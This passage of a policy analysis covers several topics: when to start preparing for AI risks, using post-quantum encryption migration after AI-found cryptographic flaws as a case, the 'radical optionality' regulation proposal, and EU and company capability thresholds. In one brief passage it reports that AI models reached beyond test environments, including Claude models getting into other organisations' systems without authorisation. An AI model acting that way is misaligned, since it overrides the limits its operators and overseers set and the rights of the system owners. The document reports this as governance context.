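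It should also move the loan papers to new encryption first. If it can do so within two years, the sum for those papers falls to 12 and their chance of exposure falls to 5 percent, even if everything else takes the full seven years.

The inequality determines only whether any messages would be exposed, and the amount of damage depends on the date of the attack. An attack in year 16 would expose one year of messages for up to a year, while an attack in year 8 would expose nine years of messages, including some sent before the ministry began to migrate.

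### What AI found in 2026

The inequality applies to any kind of attack, but almost everyone who used it took z to be the arrival of a quantum computer. During 2026, AI became a second reason to worry about z.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of the company's models had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. The finding did not affect any system in use.

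The December discovery was more serious. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that secure the internet today. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies say the flaws don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

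OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government have identified the affected standards or explained whether the weaknesses break them completely or only undermine some of the assumptions behind them. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

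Outsiders can't settle this for themselves. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog about the July findings, explains that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code. Partial improvements are harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement. The public has neither code nor proof for the December discovery, so a planner has to rely on the companies and the agencies they briefed, and has no estimate of how much z has shrunk.

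### Faster migration to the same standards

The US agencies tried to convey both urgency and reassurance. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA separately urged the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning was quite rare. The next day, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards but wanted cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI was advancing so fast.

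Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and left the British timetable unchanged. But he said that the deadlines were not optional, and that organisations could no longer excuse delay by arguing that quantum computers might never arrive.

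| Who | Earlier target | Target in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agencies | 2035 | 2030 (2031 for signatures) |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | "several years out" | First half of 2027 |
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | Unchanged |
| Highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |

An executive order brought the federal deadline forward in June, before the public knew of any of these AI findings (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The companies have withheld the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether officials knew about them when the order was issued.

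The British and American positions are closer than they seem. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA wrote its guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors. Those networks carry information that must stay secret for decades, so x is large and even a small change in z can make them late. Most shops and small firms have few secrets that would matter in ten years. About 70 percent of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, Whitehouse said, and people who use reputable online services will get it through automatic updates.

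All these organisations kept their existing choice of new encryption and discussed only how fast to switch to it. Without the 2024 standards, they would have had to tell the public to abandon the old encryption before anyone had agreed on a replacement.

### How much of this was luck

The preparation worked against AI because it replaced the mathematics at risk, and it didn't matter what put that mathematics at risk. If governments had instead spent the money on detecting foreign quantum computers, or on stopping rivals from building them, they would have had nothing to use in December. Planners in other fields can look for measures that likewise work whatever the cause of the problem. If the finance ministry can move its forecasts to another supplier within a month, it is protected whether its present supplier goes bankrupt, triples its prices or loses permission to export.

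The first piece of luck was that the December weaknesses were in the old methods, not their replacements. AI had already damaged HAWK, and on 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical result about the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The companies say the December weaknesses are unrelated to that result. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers who review such incidents, found that the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are already far beyond practical reach. But the group expects the attack to improve, and Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. If AI had found a practical weakness in ML-KEM, organisations that had migrated early would have moved their secrets to a broken system.

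The timing was also lucky. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is replacing its old methods and still examining new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). The new standards did not exist six years earlier, and if AI had gained this ability ten years later, engineers might already have built them into every bank and power station.

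The people who found the weaknesses also helped by reporting them. An intelligence service that found them might have kept them secret and used them. Anthropic and OpenAI oppose restrictions on this kind of research partly because laboratories in other countries could make the same discoveries.

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid wouldn't help if AI undermined all the hard problems on which cryptography depends, a possibility for which Green made an exception. Suppose each of two methods has a 10 percent chance of failing within twenty years. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. But if half of each method's risk comes from a general advance in AI mathematics that would break both, the chance is a little over 5 percent. A hybrid is still clearly better than either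 method alone, but it protects much less against AI than the 1 percent figure implies.

For this reason, the agencies and CIRG also recommend agility, the ability to quickly replace one cryptographic method with another. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* treats it as part of the migration, because cryptography now changes faster than organisations are used to. In terms of Mosca's inequality, agility shortens y for every later migration. If the finance ministry spends seven years on this switch but keeps a full inventory of its encryption and buys equipment it can update, the next switch might take one or two years. The ministry can't know whether the new standards will fail, so this would be valuable even if they never do.

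Preparation cannot protect messages in the old encryption that an adversary has already recorded. The ministry can only work out which secrets in them are at risk and, where possible, make those secrets useless to the adversary, for example by changing a password or renegotiating a loan.

### What can wait for better AI

Early preparation costs money, and later AI might do the same work better and more cheaply. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme version of this argument. Many people who expect AI far smarter than humans think the only problem that matters is making sure it shares our goals. They reason that an AI that shares our goals can solve the other problems, and that no other preparation will help if it doesn't.

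MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reject this view. They think AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and they call the hard decisions this would force "grand challenges". Their examples include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies and races to seize resources in space. People can't leave a challenge to later AI if the challenge arises, or the chance to deal with it ends, before that AI is available. For example, if terrorists can build a new weapon in 2029, better AI that arrives in 2031 can't help to stop them before then. And countries may find it easier to agree on how to share resources in space before they know who will get there first.

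Encryption has both problems. An attack may come before a later AI could finish the switch to new encryption, and it is too late to protect a message once someone has recorded it.

AI could make the migration much faster, which strengthens the case for waiting, but the finance ministry may still have to start now to finish in time. Suppose that from year 4, AI can do the entire seven-year migration in two years. If the ministry waits for it, the work will finish in year 6, a year earlier than if it started now without AI. But if the attack comes in year 15 and papers must stay secret for 10 years, the work has to finish by year 5. The ministry can meet that date by starting now and giving the remaining work to AI in year 4. By then it will have done four sevenths of the migration, and the AI will need about 10 months for the rest.

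This calculation assumes that AI can speed up every part of the work. AI can rewrite software quickly, but it can't make a supplier deliver new hardware sooner or install an update on an old power station device that doesn't support it, so the work on hardware and old devices should start first.

For a planner, this gives a test for any problem that later AI might solve. Let a be the years until AI can do the work and the institution is allowed to use it, b the years the work will then take, and c the years until the harm arrives or the opportunity closes. Waiting is safe only if

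a + b < c

In the ministry's case, a is 4, b is 2 and c is 5, so a + b exceeds c by a year and the ministry cannot safely wait. None of these figures is certain, but the planner only needs to estimate the chance that a + b is greater than c, and should start now if that chance is too high to accept.

The test is hardest to pass when AI is the source of the danger, because a and c then tend to be close. An AI system that is good enough at mathematics to help redesign encryption may also be good enough to break it. If the help and the harm arrive in the same year, c equals a, and waiting fails if the work takes any time. Companies that test their models before release can give defenders a head start, and Anthropic and OpenAI give this as their reason for testing. But a head start of some months covers only a small part of a migration that takes years. It may also be shorter than it looks, since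 people keep discovering abilities in models after their release.

Some of the ministry's work passes the test easily. Tidying up twenty years of old spreadsheets, for example, can safely wait until AI can do it for almost nothing. Training analysts is different, because the senior staff who teach the trainees will retire whether or not AI is ready to take over. If the ministry stops training and finds in 2030 that it still needs people to check the software, better AI could shorten the course, but the teachers would already have retired.

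A large project usually has some parts that must start early and others that can wait. This year, the ministry could inventory its encryption, order the hardware that takes longest to get, and move the loan papers. It could leave much of the routine rewriting of low-risk systems until AI can do it cheaply.

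## Building the capacity to regulate first: the radical optionality proposal

Regulation, like the switch to new encryption, has parts that must start early and parts that can wait. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments avoid heavy AI rules for now and build up the staff, information and legal powers they would need to regulate well later. Even on cautious estimates, building this capacity is a good use of a modest budget. The case for the almost unlimited spending the paper recommends is much weaker. So far, the US government has done more to avoid heavy rules than to build this capacity.

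### Four assumptions

The proposal is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Winter and Bullock assume that:

1. transformative AI could really arrive within ten years;
2. nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and dangers it will bring, or how society should handle them;
3. a technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will need some government oversight;
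4. governments take years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The radical optionality proposal leaves the defense of its first assumption to others and is written for readers who already think transformative AI is possible. It supports the third with an analogy to nuclear technology. It argues that barriers to nuclear power have probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cleaner energy would have prevented. Yet hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If advanced AI has military uses on anything like that scale, governments will regulate it sooner or later, and will do it badly if they are unprepared.

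The fourth assumption separates the proposal from simply waiting, and it applies the reasoning of Mosca's inequality to regulators. Winter and Bullock list the slow steps, such as recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure ways to test models, and drafting lawful powers that officials can adapt. They don't estimate how long each step takes, but a government could look at how long its last new regulator took to set up.

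### What governments would build

Winter and Bullock start with two ways to get safety information from AI companies. Transparency requirements make companies publish it, while reporting requirements make them send it to a government agency in confidence. Publication lets academics and campaigners look for problems, and confidential reports can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both, followed by audits to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

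The Biden administration proposed a rule of this kind, which would have required companies to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Winter and Bullock estimate the burden at one email every few months from each of about five companies. Their estimate excludes the work of running the tests, though leading developers already run many of them. The companies asked for changes to the rule but did not object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it.

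Employees may know about a danger that no official report mentions. California protects workers who report lawbreaking, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect employees who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers, even if no one has broken the law.

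The proposal would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the US government, a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate. It would subsidize outside testers such as METR. It would also set federal security standards for AI laboratories, because a government can't control how people use a model that a foreign power has stolen. These standards would be voluntary, but a company would have to meet them to win government contracts.

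Winter and Bullock think hiring is the most important part of the plan. They want agencies to employ more experts than today's rules require, so that enough people are available in a crisis. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency, because AI companies can pay many times a government salary. They think even the UK's AI Security Institute, which receives about ten times as much funding as CAISI, has far too little.

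Finally, they want legal powers that can keep up with the technology. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Dean Ball opposed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the $100 million figure would have required a new bill, whereas an agency could have revised its definition much faster. However, voters have less control over an agency than over a legislature, so Winter and Bullock would limit what agencies may decide and have elected politicians supervise them.

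Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to state laws. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. If it barred states from regulating AI before agreeing on federal rules, the country could go years without either state or federal rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. Winter and Bullock expect federal law to replace some state rules eventually, but only once Congress knows what it wants in their place.

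### What the historical examples support

Winter and Bullock's main example of regulating too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress was worried about home taping, so it made manufacturers of digital recorders limit copying and pay royalties. The law became mostly obsolete almost at once, because people began to copy music on personal computers, which it didn't cover. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the early internet, which the US government largely left alone, and think that decision has turned out better.

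They also mention the International Energy Agency, which predicted for over a decade that growth in solar power would level off or fall. Instead, the industry grew by about 25 percent a year, enough to multiply its size ninefold in ten years. A regulator who had written detailed rules based on those predictions would have had the wrong rules.

These examples are good evidence against detailed early rules, although Winter and Bullock chose them to make that point. They do not show that a government can build regulatory capacity, maintain it for years and then use it well. In a later article, Bullock (2026) points to the early successes of the UK's AI Security Institute, but the institute tests models and has never had to regulate a company. Encryption is a better precedent because replacement methods were ready when AI exposed weaknesses in the old ones.

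### What capacity is worth

Suppose the imaginary finance ministry has to decide how much to give a new AI regulator. The money is well spent if

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the country needs the regulator and the regulator makes the difference, L is the loss it then prevents, and C is its cost.

Winter and Bullock make an extreme claim about this calculation. They write that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of some positive impact would justify its cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For p × L to equal 1,000 × C when p is 0.05, L must be 20,000 times C. If a regulator costs $1 billion over ten years, the benefit would have to be $20 trillion, or about two thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. The regulator would break even with a benefit of only $20 billion, so the ministry could approve it without believing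 the benefit would be anywhere near $20 trillion.

Five percent may also be too high, because several things have to happen before the regulator is useful. Suppose transformative AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving within the decade, that if it arrives it has a 20 percent chance of causing a crisis that regulation could prevent, and that the regulator would then have a 10 percent chance of preventing it. Multiplying these invented figures gives a p of 0.6 percent. If the crisis would cost $10 trillion, the regulator's expected benefit is $60 billion, or 60 times its cost. For a thousandfold return, the crisis would have to cost about $167 trillion, well over a year of world output. Even a very destructive cyberattack would cost less than that, though a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would reach it.

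Another difficulty is that "some positive impact" might be a small one. Suppose $100 trillion is at stake, and a successful measure improves the outcome by one part in a thousand. Success is then worth $100 billion, and a 5 percent chance of it is worth $5 billion. A measure that cost $5 million would repay its cost a thousand times, but one that cost $5 billion would only break even.

Unlimited spending makes sense only if each extra billion keeps helping. In the next table, the expected loss without a regulator is $600 billion (0.3 × 0.2 × $10 trillion), and each additional dollar prevents less of that loss than the one before.

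| Total spending over ten years | Share of expected loss prevented | Expected benefit | Return on the latest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 2% | $12 billion | 120 to 1 |
| $1 billion | 10% | $60 billion | 53 to 1 |
| $10 billion | 15% | $90 billion | 3.3 to 1 |
| $50 billion | 17% | $102 billion | 0.3 to 1 |

At $50 billion, the regulator still returns twice its total cost, although the last $40 billion loses money. The ministry should therefore compare each increase with other uses for the money. If stockpiling vaccines returned five dollars for every dollar, it should give the regulator $1 billion and spend the next $9 billion on vaccines. Staff may be a tighter limit than money. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and an agency that hires them may be taking them from a company's safety team or an independent tester. Governments are probably still near the top of the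 table, so the exaggeration does little harm for now.

A regulator can also misuse its powers. If the probability of misuse is m and the resulting harm is H, the test becomes p × L > C + m × H. For the $1 billion regulator with an expected benefit of $60 billion, a 5 percent chance of misuse would cancel the net gain if the harm reached $1.18 trillion. A regulator that could halt AI development might do that much damage by delaying useful products for years, but one that could only collect reports and run tests almost certainly couldn't.

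Winter and Bullock draw a similar line. They deliberately leave out any expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry. They think the Department of War abused such powers in its dispute with Anthropic to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that a government might need the same powers in a real emergency. They suggest, as one safeguard, letting officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

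The opposite danger is that the regulator is weakened before anyone needs it. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a government severely weakens it, the chance that it is still intact after six years is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and its expected benefit at that point falls by nearly half. Such weakening can happen quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees weapons testing to shrink from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, with projected savings of $300 million a year. By that September, staffing had recovered to only 45 positions. The GAO, which audits for Congress, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

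Political control makes this kind of decay more likely. A reader commented on Bullock's article that the Supreme Court had just ended the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US technology regulator, whose members the president can now remove at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff. A regulator that has lost its expertise may even be worse than none if companies and the public still assume that somebody is checking.

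### Rival approaches

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, defends what he calls permissionless innovation, in which developers may try new things by default, the government enforces existing laws, and industry agrees on voluntary standards. On this view, nobody can know in advance which experiments will be valuable, so anyone who wants to stop one should have to show that it does harm. Someone who holds this view has reason to distrust a regulator with spare staff, because the staff will look for something to regulate. Bullock accepts that he can't rule this out, but replies that fast progress in AI could produce a sudden public demand for regulation, and that companies would then prefer a regulator that knew what it was doing. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a demand is likely, but someone who is sure that AI will remain an ordinary technology will put p close to zero and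 see the regulator mostly as a risk.

In its strictest form, the precautionary principle bars anyone from doing something that might endanger the public until they have shown that it is safe. For AI, that could mean licences like those for new drugs. The EU uses a milder form that weighs the drawbacks of regulating against those of not regulating. Winter and Bullock think this form might be compatible with their proposal. The strongest case for the strict form is that human extinction would be an unlimited loss, so even a tiny chance of it outweighs any ordinary benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that research would continue in authoritarian countries whatever democracies did.

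Their case for nearly unlimited spending also relies on multiplying a small probability by an enormous stake. They can fairly say that their policy costs only money, while a ban would give up everything useful that AI might do. This difference means a smaller probability can justify the spending than would justify a ban, but they still need to estimate what the spending would achieve.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence by agreement. Its supporters have a strong reply to Winter and Bullock: an option to regulate is worthless if superintelligence arrives before the regulator is ready, and a delay would give governments time to prepare. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty that would prohibit frontier development, and they think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they invite people who want such a treaty to support their measures in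 the meantime. This makes sense because nobody could enforce an agreed delay without inspectors who understood what companies were training. Governments that had already hired and trained those inspectors could choose to delay without having to trust their rivals to keep their word.

Dean Ball tries to plan for both today's AI systems and the much more powerful ones that may follow. His "no regrets" measures have much in common with optionality, but he wants private governance to do at least as much as government regulation. In his scheme, and in a similar one by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the government certifies private regulators that compete to oversee AI companies. Hadfield's 2026 work on legal infrastructure also prioritizes the institutions that make and apply rules over the rules themselves. Competition could make the private regulators quick and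 efficient, but companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient. Winter and Bullock therefore think both schemes need a well-funded public office to supervise the regulators, which is the kind of capacity they want to build.

Optionality also suits the AI industry. Companies benefit immediately from the lack of heavy rules, while the public gets a capable regulator only if governments fund and staff one. In the meantime, the companies grow richer and more customers depend on them, which makes control slow and costly, as Collingridge warned. OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for more government testing of models. They probably support such measures partly because the measures are sensible and partly because they cost the companies little.

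Winter and Bullock are open about wanting to spare the industry unnecessary costs, and that doesn't make them wrong. But they say only that regulation should start when transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, which is vague enough that ministers could deny every year that the time had come. Ministers could meet this objection by publishing now which events would make them act.

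### What the United States has built

California and New York have come closest to the proposal. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their policies for managing catastrophic risks. The largest companies already published similar documents voluntarily, so the laws mainly prevent them from stopping. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. An engineer on another team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections, which cover reports of lawbreaking.

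Winter and Bullock consider these state laws second best. Most states have no secure way to handle confidential reports about frontier models, and one set of federal requirements would be simpler for everyone. But the federal government has tried to restrain state laws before setting federal requirements to replace them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order meant to protect American AI innovation from differing state rules.

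Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order gave agencies until 1 August to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, and told them to widen the routes for hiring cybersecurity specialists. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the order asks companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, whereas an earlier draft asked for 90 days. These measures are an inexpensive start on the kind of capacity Winter and Bullock want. But a company can withdraw from the voluntary framework when it has something awkward to disclose, which is when the government would most need the information.

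On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, and six AI companies joined him in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, and that for now the new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI. The order did not change the laws that govern AI, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislation on the term. In early December, Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI".

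The new wording will make planning a little harder. AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities. If officials use the same word for a spam filter, a department that reads about preparing for superintelligence can't tell whether that means software it already has or something nobody has built.

The accord has more substance. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

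- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including any role in cyberattacks or in biological and chemical threats.
- **An internal team** checks that those controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- **An outside auditor** assesses the controls independently.
- **A committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

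The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

Winter and Bullock also want outside audits, but they want the government to learn from the results. Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no regulator can penalise a company that drops the arrangement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as industry self-regulation that leaves room for later laws. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". Five months earlier, Winter and Bullock had written that companies might well draft better standards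 than a government could, but would have no legal authority to make a defecting company follow them.

The Pentagon's experience shows how hard it is to fill the posts. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs Responsible AI, a programme meant to keep military AI safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions for this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit behind that figure, adds that the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. That is 126 uses for each filled position, although the military services also have staff of their own.

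The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors they had run into problems during that time that working together would have helped solve.

This office oversees the military's own AI and has no general authority over AI companies, so it isn't the kind of regulator Winter and Bullock have in mind. It is still a useful warning, because seven of its approved posts were empty. A finance ministry that funds a regulator should check how many of its posts are filled. If the invented regulator's chance of preventing a crisis fell in proportion to its staff, from 10 percent to 3 percent, its expected benefit would fall from $60 billion to $18 billion.

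The defence act for 2026 also requires the Pentagon to have an AI Futures Steering Committee. Judging by its name, the committee should do the kind of early thinking that Winter and Bullock recommend. But a committee can exist without meeting, as the Responsible AI council did for months, and that council still has no charter. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and the Pentagon agreed. Congress could ask for the same details about the steering committee, and for its attendance records.

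## Rules that take effect at a threshold: the EU AI Act and company commitments

Governments that hold off on heavy regulation can decide now what would make them act. They often do this with a threshold, a measured level of computing power or AI capability at which a duty or safeguard takes effect. The EU has set one in law, and the leading AI companies have written their own. The main advantage of a threshold over a deadline is that nobody has to predict when AI will reach it. But someone has to measure the right thing and have a response ready, and both proved difficult in 2026.

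### The EU's figure for computing power

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly those so capable that their failures could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

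A developer can estimate the total before training begins. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Halving the number of parameters would reduce this to 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

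A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. After the Commission formally designates a model, the company must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. The threshold therefore determines who has to make the first argument, but the Commission can still decide either way.

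The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. This avoids the problem with the fixed cost figure in California's SB 1047.

### Why computing power is a loose guide to capability

Legislators chose computing power as the measure because they could not write a test for abilities that no model had yet. Models trained with more computing power can usually do more, and an auditor can check the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations per second would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

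The link between computing power and ability weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. Suppose they need only a third as much computing power each year to produce the same abilities. Matching a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in 2024 would then take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in 2026 and 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028. DeepSeek has already trained the base of its leading reasoning model with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold. That estimate comes from the company's figures of 37 billion parameters used for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens.

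Developers also use more computing power when a model runs. Kelly and colleagues found that extra time to reason can make a model much more consistent at mathematics, with no further training. The Act counts the computing power a developer uses to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning, but not the computing power a customer later pays for to get better answers.

The Commission faces pressure to lower the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because smaller models can now do what once took that much computation, and to raise it, because growing budgets will soon put ordinary models over it. Which change is right depends on the rule's purpose. The Act defines the relevant abilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold as those models improve. But a model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer when every other model can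 do the same, which is a reason not to raise it.

The threshold is still useful as a first filter. It is easy to apply, a company wrongly included can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. Designation works only if the Commission has enough expert staff to notice such a model.

### Deadlines that the EU had to move

Much of the AI Act takes effect on set dates. Its rules for high-risk systems cover uses such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit, and require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The EU postponed these rules with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

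| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay occurred mainly because Europe's standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. Several countries had also failed to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

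The delay occurred because legislators set a date for the duties without knowing how long it would take to write the standards. Unexpected developments in AI did not cause the delay, so it is poor evidence that the EU misjudged the technology.

The Commission had first proposed something closer to monitor-and-adapt. The duties would have started six months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, or twelve months for products, and no later than the new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Tying the start to the standards would have matched the real obstacle better, but a company can't budget for a date that depends on a committee. Industry experts also help write the standards, and some of their employers would have gained from delaying them.

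Other facts are better evidence that the law came too early. The Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations, under pressure from the arrival of ChatGPT. The ban on nudification apps fills another gap. Expectations in Brussels have also changed. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, officials thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it "already next year".

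The dates were premature, but this is a weaker argument against the whole law. The EU moved two deadlines and added a ban while keeping the law's structure, and it can change the computing threshold without another amendment. But the postponement put companies that had prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage. They had paid for work that slower competitors could put off for another 16 months, so fewer companies will prepare early next time.

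### What the companies have promised

The companies' own thresholds are based on what a model can do. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a test shows a certain ability, it will add a safeguard, withhold the model or stop training it. Colleagues who disagree about whether AI will first be able to run a major cyberattack in 2027 or 2035 can still agree on what to do once a test shows that it can. California and New York require the largest developers to publish frameworks of this kind, but the companies choose the thresholds.

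| Company | Threshold | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too |
| Google DeepMind | A Critical Capability Level for each danger, with an alert below it | The alert starts a response plan, and reaching the level calls for a review of the safeguards |
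| Anthropic | Originally AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards for increasingly capable models | Originally a pause in training if the next set was not ready |

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now publishes a safety plan and regular risk reports, and its willingness to hold back depends partly on whether competitors do the same. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.

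The three frameworks can therefore treat the same model differently. Google DeepMind's alert is meant to go off before a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI's Critical level can stop work on a model even if nobody plans to release it. Anthropic's framework leaves the most to its leaders' judgement.

An alert set below the real threshold is useful because tests are noisy. Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it can do 50 percent of the tasks in some hazardous field, and tests it on 40 tasks. A model whose true rate is 55 percent would score below 50 percent, and so appear safe, about one time in five. If the company set an alert at 40 percent, it would miss that model about 2 percent of the time. The lower alert would also cause more false alarms. A model with a true rate of 35 percent would set it off nearly a third of the time.

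### OpenAI reaches its highest threshold

OpenAI had to use its Critical level on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. Acting before it had a definite result was a sensible response to a noisy test.

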